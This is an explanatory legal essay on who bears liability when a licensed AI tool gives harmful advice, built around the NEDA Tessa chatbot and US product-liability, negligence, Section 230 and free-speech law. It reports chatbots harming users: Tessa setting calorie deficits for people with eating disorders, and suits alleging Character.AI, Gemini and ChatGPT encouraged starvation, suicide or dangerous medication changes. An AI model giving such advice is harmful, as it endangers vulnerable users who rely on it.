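# Who is liable when a licensed AI tool gives harmful advice: the developer, the integrator or the deploying organization

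## Who stands between an AI tool and the person it advises

Liability for harmful advice from an AI tool is the legal duty to compensate a person who relied on the tool's output and suffered injury, illness or financial loss. When one company trains a model, builds a product on it and offers that product to the public, the injured person has one obvious party to sue. Many charities, clinics and public bodies instead license their tools. The organization the injured person dealt with may then have written none of the software, and the companies that wrote it may know nothing about that person or the setting. Lawyers in the United States, the European Union and England mostly apply rules that courts and legislatures developed for older problems, such as faulty goods and careless professionals.

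Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. In a small 2023 case over the chatbot, the parties involved disagreed publicly about who had done what.

### The Tessa chatbot

Researchers at Washington University School of Medicine, Stanford and other universities wrote the original Tessa, with funding from NEDA. It delivered a prevention program called Body Positive, made up of an introduction and eight short text conversations on topics such as media images, exercise and critical comments. The program was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder, and the researchers screened out anyone who already had one. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based design, in which the software picks from answers that people have written in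 advance, so the investigators control the wording. The conversations ran on the platform of X2AI, a private company that later renamed itself Cass.

"Rule-based" only partly describes Tessa. X2AI's platform included an algorithm that classified users' replies as positive or negative, and Chan and colleagues call the result a hybrid. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* goes further and denies that Tessa was truly rule-based, citing a user who said they hated their own appearance and personality and received the reply "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The example is weak support because Chan and colleagues present the same exchange as a case of a prewritten reply that didn't suit the user's message, which can happen in a purely scripted chatbot.

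Between December 2019 and May 2020, seven of the researchers spent at most 60 hours in total reading transcripts of 2,409 users' exchanges with this version of Tessa, which included 52,129 user comments. They found things they had not foreseen. For example, when prompted for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat," and the scripted reply congratulated the user on the hard work. The team rewrote that reply. The researchers also ran a randomized trial with 700 high-risk women, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). Concern about weight and shape fell somewhat more among women who had the chatbot than among women on a waiting list (by about a fifth of a standard deviation), and after six months their odds of not having a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

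NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Cass ran the software and charged NEDA nothing. Later that year, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass installed what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade," with an "enhanced question and answer feature." The feature used generative AI, which composes new answers instead of choosing among prewritten ones. Press accounts mention no second trial or transcript review for the upgraded version.

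Complaints began in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who ran a Massachusetts eating-disorder charity, produced screenshots of Tessa steering her away from "unhealthy" snacks such as chips and toward fruit. NEDA passed the screenshots on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says the wording came from the pre-scripted text, not generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the research team, says her team did not write it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA told Cass that a generated answer fell outside its guidelines. Liz Thompson, then NEDA's chief executive, said she did not know what he was referring to.

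Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its telephone helpline. On March 31, 2023, two weeks after the helpline's staff won a union election, Thompson wrote to volunteers that the charity would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology." The staff called this retaliation, and Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) gives their side. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice president, blamed growing call volumes, longer waits and more legal liability for the organization. Thompson later said that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline.

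The news drew curious visitors to the site, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is ordinary diet advice, but it is close to the worst advice for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell published her account on May 29. She says NEDA first posted that it was a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30.

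Rauws maintains that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, and that generated answers carried disclaimers. In this instance, he said, the chatbot had recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Thompson replied in the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), "We were not consulted about that and we did not authorize that." Neither that article nor Michigan Public's quotes the contract. Some evidence supports Thompson's claim that she did not know. Around the time of the shutdown she was still describing Tessa as "a closed system" with fixed replies, according to Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023). That is consistent with NEDA never having been told, but also with its having received a notice and not understood it.

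Even the technical cause is somewhat uncertain. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) treats Tessa as a scripted program throughout and attributes the failure to unreviewed content changes or vendor updates. Rauws's account deserves more weight because he ran the system and his admission was awkward for his own company.

Nobody appears to have sued over the advice. The only legal proceeding on record is a labor charge against NEDA, filed on May 8, 2023 and withdrawn by the end of that month, according to the National Labor Relations Board docket *NEDA* (2023). The AI Incident Database's *Cass* page links to 46 reports on the episode, and its summary mentions no court case. The people who publicized the advice were testing the tool, so no identified person claimed to have followed the advice and fallen ill. No judge has therefore ruled on the contract or decided whose account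 is right.

### Developer, integrator and deployer

Three roles recur in cases like this one. The developer is the company that trains the underlying AI model. The integrator builds a tool on a model and licenses that tool to others. The deployer is the organization that offers the tool to the public or uses it on the people it serves. Cass was the integrator and NEDA the deployer. Cass was also the vendor, the company that licenses the tool to the deployer. The vendor is usually the integrator and sometimes the developer. The press accounts do not name the developer of the generative model.

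Sources use these terms differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the integrator the "deployer" and the organization at the end of the chain the "user," while the EU's AI Act calls a system's developer the "provider" and the organization that puts the system to use the "deployer."

Whatever the labels, Reed and colleagues describe a mismatch between knowledge and control. Developers know their models' general limitations and failure modes but not how anyone will use them. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. The organization at the end understands its own use best and may be ignorant of defects that others found further back, sometimes because suppliers treat that knowledge as commercially confidential. Some risks arise only from the combination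 of components, so that nobody sees them until the tool is running. Applied to Tessa, with a column for testing, the picture looks like this:

| Party | In the Tessa case | Controls | Knows | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever trained the generative model | Training and model-wide safeguards | General failure modes, not the final use | The model in general |
| Integrator | Cass | The platform, its filters and each upgrade | What changed, and when | The whole tool before each release |
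| Deployer | NEDA | Whether to offer the tool, to whom, and what help stands beside it | Its visitors, and which advice harms them | The finished tool from outside, if it has reason to look |

The university researchers fit none of the rows. They had the clinical knowledge and had done all the documented testing, yet Fitzsimmons-Craft told WIRED (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023) that she did not know how the weight-loss advice had got into the chatbot. In their 2022 paper, the researchers had recommended reviewing transcripts regularly even for a finished program, because any later change could introduce new faults. They had seen this happen in January 2020, when the unsubscribe function stopped working properly after a system-wide reminder message. Their recommendation was sound, but by late 2022 Cass was making the changes.

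The problem may not have been hard for NEDA to catch. Thompson told VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* that 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages (roughly 25) were off-message replies. At that rate, a reviewer reading messages at random would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The researchers' reviewers read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less. The 0.1% figure is NEDA's and comes from a period when, by its account, people were trying to trick the chatbot, so ordinary traffic might have contained fewer bad replies. Maxwell found the problem in one conversation because she knew what to ask. A deployer with expert staff can do the same if it suspects a problem.

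Blocking the output was a cheaper option for Cass. Reddy and Reddy built a filter that checks both the question and the answer for calorie targets, weigh-ins and similar content, and report that it stopped every unsafe prompt in their synthetic tests. Because they designed it knowing what had gone wrong, the result is weak evidence that it would catch failures no one has seen yet, but it does suggest that modest engineering could have prevented this one.

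Deployers may not hear about AI failures from the companies involved. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

One company can also fill more than one of the three roles. Character.AI offers its chatbots directly to the public, with no deploying organization in between. Kentucky's attorney general is suing the company over conversations in which the chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). In North Carolina, parents have sued Google, alleging that its Gemini AI, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). In that case,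 Google trained the model and supplied the tool, and the school was the deploying organization.

### Whom the injured person can sue, and what they must prove

Suppose a NEDA visitor with a history of anorexia had followed Tessa's calorie advice, relapsed and ended up in hospital. The visitor could not sue Tessa. Under English law, an AI system cannot be liable because it has no legal personality, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The law firm Freshfields notes that responsibility therefore has to fall on someone else. American tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury, likewise concerns the wrongful acts of persons.

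If a paid helpline worker gives dangerous advice carelessly, the employer is normally liable for that worker's negligence, even if the employer was not careless itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists it among the less straightforward issues that the English statement covers. With a chatbot, there is no worker to sue and no worker's negligence for the employer to be liable for. The visitor has to find carelessness in something people did, such as releasing the upgrade unannounced or pointing vulnerable visitors to a tool that nobody had rechecked.

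The next step is to separate contract from tort. Contractual duties are ones that the parties chose, whereas tort duties apply whether or not anyone agreed to them. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, notes that where there is no contract, negligence is likely to remain the main route for AI-related harm in England. The quarrel between Rauws and Thompson is about contract. Even if Rauws is right that the terms allowed the upgrade, that is an agreement between Cass and NEDA, and it does not by itself defeat a visitor's claim in tort. It matters more afterwards, when the two organizations argue over which of them bears the loss. (Tessa did ask visitors to accept terms of service; how far licence terms can shift liability is a separate matter.)

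Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, lists the elements a claimant must prove, and each would be disputed in a case over harmful AI advice.

The claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. NEDA invited people at risk of eating disorders to its site, which makes a duty easy to argue. Cass knew what the tool was for. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the claimant, and may never have known that an eating-disorder charity was using it.

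Breach means failing to take the care that the duty required. Against Cass, the visitor would point to the generative feature in a tool that its designers had deliberately built without one. Against NEDA, the visitor would cite the October complaint and the closure of the helpline. NEDA would answer that it could not test a change it had never heard about. That defense is good if Thompson's account is true, but poor if Cass had given notice or if the early-2023 episode happened as Rauws described.

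Causation has a factual part and a legal part. For the first, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, which is difficult when the illness came first and diet advice is everywhere. For the second, the claimant must show that the link is direct enough, which usually depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that many AI errors are unforeseeable. Tessa is a poor example of this because diet talk was the obvious hazard for a chatbot on this subject, even though no one could have predicted the exact sentence. Fitzsimmons-Craft has said that her team scripted every response because "A.I. isn't ready for this population."

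Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law recognizes. A relapse that needs hospital treatment qualifies. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a person who lost money through a public body's benefits chatbot would start with a weaker claim than the relapsed patient.

Under American strict liability, a person injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller however careful the seller was. One reason courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss better than an injured consumer can. The claimant must still prove that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury.

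Tessa fits that list badly. Whether an AI tool counts as a product is contested. Cass charged NEDA nothing, and NEDA charged its visitors nothing, so it is not obvious that anyone made a sale. The version NEDA adopted in February 2022 had done well in a randomized trial, and the generative feature, if that was the defect, arrived months later in an update.

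## Product liability and negligence claims against the vendor in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, which judges develop case by case. Many of them borrow from the Restatements of Torts, which set out the common rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatements. The NEDA visitor could sue Cass in strict liability and, if the court decided that Tessa was not a product, in negligence.

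Cass would have weak grounds for objecting that it had licensed the tool instead of selling it, or that it had charged nothing. The Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to commercial lessors in 1994, and the Restatement (Third) covers businesses that give products away to promote them or some other commercial activity. The timing of the upgrade is a harder problem for the visitor, because courts traditionally ask whether a product was defective when it left the seller's hands. But Cass ran Tessa on its own platform, so the software never left its hands, and the visitor could argue that Cass supplied the product anew in every conversation.

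That leaves the question of whether something that produces sentences can be a product at all.

### Books, charts and apps

Most states built their product liability law on section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. It also includes other things when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property.

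Judges first applied these ideas to information in cases about printed matter. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts sued Putnam after they used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat and both ended up needing liver transplants. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would stop people from sharing them. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule for how-to books about dangerous activities, but the judges saw no workable line between a book on exercising properly and a book on living a good life.

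The plaintiffs' better argument was an analogy to aeronautical charts. During the 1980s several courts held that the charts Jeppesen publishes for pilots are products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) the figures on the chart were correct, but Jeppesen had drawn two views of the same approach at different scales, which misled the crew. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) the error was in the government's landing procedure, but Jeppesen was still strictly liable for the chart it had made from that procedure. The Ninth Circuit accepted these rulings in *Winter* but distinguished them. It reasoned that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. The court said another analogy to a chart might be "[c]omputer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed." A product can be defective without inflicting the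 injury itself, as when a faulty compass leads its owner over a cliff.

Tessa resembles both the chart and the book. A person who asks it how much to eat gets a number and acts on it, much as a pilot acts on an altitude from a chart. Tessa also closely fits the remark about software, because it gave weight-loss advice when its designers built it to prevent eating disorders, but that remark was an aside and did not decide the issue. However, the text Maxwell received could have come from a diet book, and in *Smith v. Linn* Pennsylvania's courts refused to treat one such book, *The Last Chance Diet*, as a product after a reader died from complications of the diet.

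Books are protected from strict liability because authors who face it may decide not to write. That reason is weaker for chatbots. Nobody decided to tell Maxwell to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day, so there was no author to deter. Still, a company facing the same liability might withdraw a tool that helps most of its users.

Courts have had to sort software and other media as well, with mixed results:

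| Case | What the plaintiff blamed | Product? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James v. Meow Media* (federal appeals court, 2002) | Video games, films and internet content | No | The ideas they conveyed are separate from their tangible containers |
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (Florida trial court, 2022) | An app that distracted a driver | Yes | The claim arose from the app, not from ideas in it |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California trial court, 2023) | Facebook | No | A platform that connects users is more like a service |
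| *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (federal trial court, 2023) | Particular functions of social media platforms | Yes, for some functions | Those functions resemble tangible property more than they resemble ideas |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on a chatbot makes the same distinction between app and ideas. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and also with one presented as a licensed therapist. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind the app), its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all of the claims to proceed.

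Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Judge Anne Conway held that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Some of the allegations concerned what the characters had said about sex and suicide. Others were that the company had built the app without age confirmation, a way to report problems or a way for users to exclude indecent content, and with characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway allowed the design claims to go ahead because the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects."

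That last step is weak because almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot depends on some design choice, so a careful lawyer can redraft a complaint about content as a complaint about design. Vendors can fairly object that this would leave the rule in *Winter* with little effect. One way to preserve the rule is to ask whether the plaintiff can describe the safer design without mentioning any particular sentence. Age checks pass that test, as would several changes to Tessa, such as leaving out the generative feature, asking visitors whether they already have an eating disorder, or handing certain topics to a human. A claim that Tessa should not have mentioned 2,000 calories would fail it.

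The ruling has limited authority. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. One of the decisions she cited, about the dating app Grindr, was a recommendation that no judge had adopted before the parties ended that case. In January 2026, Garcia and the defendants told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended the case before a jury could decide the claims or an appeals court could review the ruling.

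### Manufacture, design and warning

Once the plaintiff has a product, the next step is the defect. American law recognizes three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a thousand, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was. NEDA estimated that about one in a thousand of Tessa's messages was off-message. Cass presumably never intended those replies, so a visitor could argue that each one was a manufacturing defect. Cass would answer that a generative model varies its answers by design, so the bad ones are a result of the design rather than a departure from it. Cass is probably right, and if so the visitor would have to argue that the design itself was defective.

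Courts use two tests for design defects. One, the consumer expectations test from the Restatement (Second), treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI rely on this test. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the family pleads that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

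The test looks favorable to the NEDA visitor, because few people would expect an eating-disorder charity's chatbot to set a calorie deficit. But advice to lose one or two pounds a week is unremarkable and not dangerous to an ordinary adult, so the visitor would have to persuade the court that the relevant consumers are people at risk of an eating disorder. California's Supreme Court allowed for this in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), saying that experts may testify about what a limited group of users expects. The court also restricted the test, however, to situations where consumers can form reasonable minimum expectations of safety. Cass would say that ordinary people have no settled expectations about generative AI, or that they know it makes mistakes.

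The other test, risk-utility, compares the design with a safer one. In the Restatement (Third) version, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced the foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The core of the comparison is an inequality:

B < P × L

Here B is the extra cost of the alternative, including any usefulness lost, P is the reduction in the probability of injury, and L is the size of the loss. Judge Learned Hand wrote a version of this formula for negligence in 1947. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of Tessa's roughly 25 off-message replies led to a relapse that cost $40,000 to treat, the expected loss would be 25 × 0.01 × $40,000, or $10,000, before any compensation for suffering. A filter that stopped all of those replies would be worth installing if it cost less than $10,000 over the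 same traffic.

Tessa is an unusually good case for this test because the alternative, the scripted version, had already done well in a trial. Cass could say that the scripted version often replied clumsily and that visitors wanted a chatbot that could answer questions, which are real drawbacks. But Cass could have kept the generative feature and blocked advice on calories and weight loss, which has almost no value on that website. Reddy and Reddy's later filter suggests that this was feasible, though a jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to expect such a filter in 2022.

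The comparison is closer for a general-purpose chatbot. Blocking all diet advice would deprive millions of people of ordinary help to protect a minority of users, and the vendor may not know who they are. The plaintiff would need a narrower alternative, such as a design that changes the chatbot's answers when a user mentions a history of anorexia.

The test depends on the state. California allows either one, and under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test and refused to make plaintiffs prove an alternative design, which a Texas statute requires. The same visitor's claim could therefore be much easier or harder to win depending on where the case was heard.

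The remaining kind of defect is an inadequate warning. Rauws says that Tessa's generated answers carried disclaimers. A disclaimer helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case over false statements from ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that the warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact. That reasoning concerns how readers understand a statement, so it transfers poorly to product liability claims over harmful advice, where a warning has to tell users about the danger. "This answer may be inaccurate" does not tell a person with anorexia that the tool may encourage her to eat less. Under the Restatement (Third), a warning also does not excuse a seller from adopting a safer design that it could reasonably have used.

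In Florida, a plaintiff who never read a product's warning, or who already knew the risk, cannot base a failure-to-warn claim on the warning's contents. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the mother should have had to allege that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's technology. Judge Conway found no authority for that requirement and accepted the mother's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers.

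NEDA stood between Cass and Tessa's users. Where a supplier can reasonably rely on an intermediary to pass on a warning, warning the intermediary may be enough. Cass's position is much stronger if it clearly told NEDA that Tessa would now compose its own answers and what could go wrong. A contract clause permitting upgrades would hardly count as such a warning.

### Proving that the advice caused the harm

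Plaintiffs often have better evidence in chatbot cases than in the book cases because the software usually keeps a record. A transcript can show what the chatbot said, when it said it and sometimes that the user agreed to follow the advice, whereas a reader who copied a mistake from a diet book had to prove which page it was on.

Two pending suits over ChatGPT's health advice allege a relatively direct link between the advice and the harm. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly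 Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse it of effectively practicing medicine without a license. If the transcript contains such a schedule and she followed it, the remaining question about causation is mostly medical. The pastor's claim is harder because he must show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the advice.

The NEDA visitor, who was ill before the conversation, would have a harder case than either of them. The visitor's best evidence would be a change in eating that began soon after it and matched the numbers Tessa gave.

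Vendors can also defend themselves by pointing to human choices made between the output and the injury. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Because that case involves a third person's crime rather than a patient following advice addressed to them, a win for OpenAI would offer little guidance on harmful health advice. When a clinician reads the output before the patient, as in the Alabama suit *Sampson v. HeartWise* over heart-screening software, the vendor can blame the clinician's judgment.

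### When the model belongs to another company

Everything so far concerns the vendor, which in Tessa's case was the integrator. The developer of the model inside the tool supplies a component, as a tire maker does, and the Restatement (Third) has a special rule for component suppliers. As the Florida court stated the rule in *Garcia*, a component maker is liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A company that only sells a sound part to a manufacturer who misuses it is not liable.

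Garcia's claim against Google tested this rule. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start the company, which launched its app in 2022. From May 2023 Google Cloud supplied the specialized chips that ran the company's model. Google argued that nothing proprietary to it had gone into the app. Conway agreed that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not make Google a component supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing infrastructure. Conway found these allegations sufficient at the pleading stage.

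Treating the supply of infrastructure as substantial participation stretches the rule. In an earlier Florida federal case that Conway cited, the court found that a company that designed car seats together with the carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them, because most parts are made to fit a finished product. Renting out computing power seems further from the design of the product than designing the seats was. The allegations about Google's technology and its former engineers are a better basis for the result. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google strongly disagrees with the ruling and says it did not create, design or manage the app.

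Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrong. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, which Conway inferred from internal research in which Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman objects that the judge could not consider what Google did to correct the problem after 2021. The objection is fair, but it applies to every ruling on a motion to dismiss, because the defendant's evidence comes later. Garcia settled before Google's evidence was heard.

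The unnamed developer of Tessa's generative model probably has a good defense if Cass simply paid for access to a general-purpose model. Advice to lose weight gradually is reasonable for most people, so a model that gives it is not defective. The danger came from Cass putting the model in front of people with eating disorders. The result would change if the developer's engineers had helped Cass adapt the model for that audience, or if the fault lay in the model itself, for instance if it invented drug doses in every tool that used it. Claims against the supplier become more valuable when the integrator runs out of money, as Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 illustrates.

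The component rule does not apply when the developer also supplies the tool. In the North Carolina case over Gemini on school laptops, the parents have sued Google directly for product liability, Law360 reports. They accuse the company of negligently rolling out a dangerous version of Gemini.

### Negligence without a product

If a court decides that a chatbot is not a product, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence, but *Winter* seems unfavorable to them here too. The Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. It also refused to require a warning, because a publisher could not write one without first checking the text. It cited similar rulings for the publisher of a nursing textbook and for Planned Parenthood, which a New York court had found not liable for a misstatement in a contraceptive pamphlet.

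A vendor such as Cass differs from Putnam, which published other people's work, because it built the system that composed the answers, decided when to change it, and could read every reply. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily, citing *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which a California court held liable after it had tested a product and awarded its seal. A vendor that advertises its tool as clinically validated arguably does something similar.

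In the litigation over social media and teenagers, a California state court held that the platforms were not products but still let the families sue for negligence. Conway reached a comparable result on duty for different reasons. Florida law imposes no general duty to prevent another person's suicide without custody of that person, and Garcia conceded that the defendants did not have custody. But Florida also recognizes a duty whenever someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control. Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public.

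A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the vendor was careless, and evidence of good practice can defeat the claim. In *Walters*, according to Quinn Emanuel, the court treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false output as evidence that it had not been negligent. Cass would need comparable evidence for the upgraded Tessa. A vendor's test records can help either side.

### Free speech and Section 230

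Vendors have two defenses that could end a claim before a court reaches these issues. One is the First Amendment. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that an algorithm is expressive when it carries out its owner's choice of message, but may not be when an AI tool makes that choice.

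If that distinction survives, courts would treat the two versions of Tessa differently. The researchers chose the wording of the scripted replies, so those replies are human expression in the ordinary sense, while the generated replies have a much weaker claim to protection. Although no judge has set out to produce this result, it seems sensible that the safer, scripted version would also be harder to sue over.

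The question remains open and is being litigated in other cases. Plaintiffs suing Google over the suicide of a Gemini user told a federal judge in June 2026 that the chatbot's outputs "are not speech at all," according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed at Florida State University is making a similar argument against OpenAI. In the social media litigation, a court that denied Meta's post-trial motion distinguished harm from content from harm from design features, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to overturn the ruling on appeal. If an appeals court rejected the distinction, that would also weaken the reasoning in *Garcia*.

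The other defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many suits over users' posts, but it fits generated answers poorly because the vendor's own system wrote them. Quinn Emanuel finds that courts have mostly applied ordinary tort law to conversational AI without discussing the statute. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports one such ruling, in which a Delaware judge let a claim over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot proceed on ordinary defamation precedents.

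Courts are also limiting Section 230 in related cases, though not uniformly. In *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, a federal court in California indicated that Section 230 may not cover advertising that a platform's own generative tools produce, according to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's claims over Instagram's design to proceed despite Section 230. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* criticizes that decision for severely limiting the statute in Massachusetts. Courts disagree about recommendation algorithms. A federal appeals court let a claim against TikTok proceed in 2024, while a New York appeals court held in 2025 that Meta's algorithms were protected editorial functions.

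Cass might still try the defense. Rauws has said that the upgraded Tessa drew only on authoritative sources, and if it had copied a health agency's diet page word for word, the information would arguably have come from someone else. That argument is much weaker when the model selects, combines and rephrases material. *Brocklesby* also suggests that a tool-maker cannot escape strict liability because its data came from an official source.

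### Suits against OpenAI in 2026

The largest group of chatbot claims is in California. In February 2026, the state court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding is named *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the coordination order is procedural and does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In another procedural ruling in April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. He found that the related state case would not resolve every claim, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

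On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts, and Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state that proves the claims were misleading does not need to show that ChatGPT is a product or that it was defectively designed. The states also allege that OpenAI released model after model with insufficient safety testing, and they list dangerous medical advice among the harms. The suits may bring out internal documents that private plaintiffs can use. Four more people sued in San Francisco on October 14, and the organization behind their suits expects the cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

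All of these defendants dealt with the public directly, so these cases will provide little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a vendor and a charity or clinic that licensed its tool.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer for defective design, inadequate warnings or breach of an express warranty, and also under strict liability. An organization that deploys a system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a company's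 liability.

For the NEDA visitor, the bill would mainly remove the argument over books and charts. Cass would probably count as a developer under the bill because it built and ran the tool. NEDA would probably fall outside the provision on deployers because, by its own account, it did not know about the upgrade. The visitor would still have to prove a defect and causation.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it. Durbin did not run for re-election, so another senator would have to take his place in reintroducing it.

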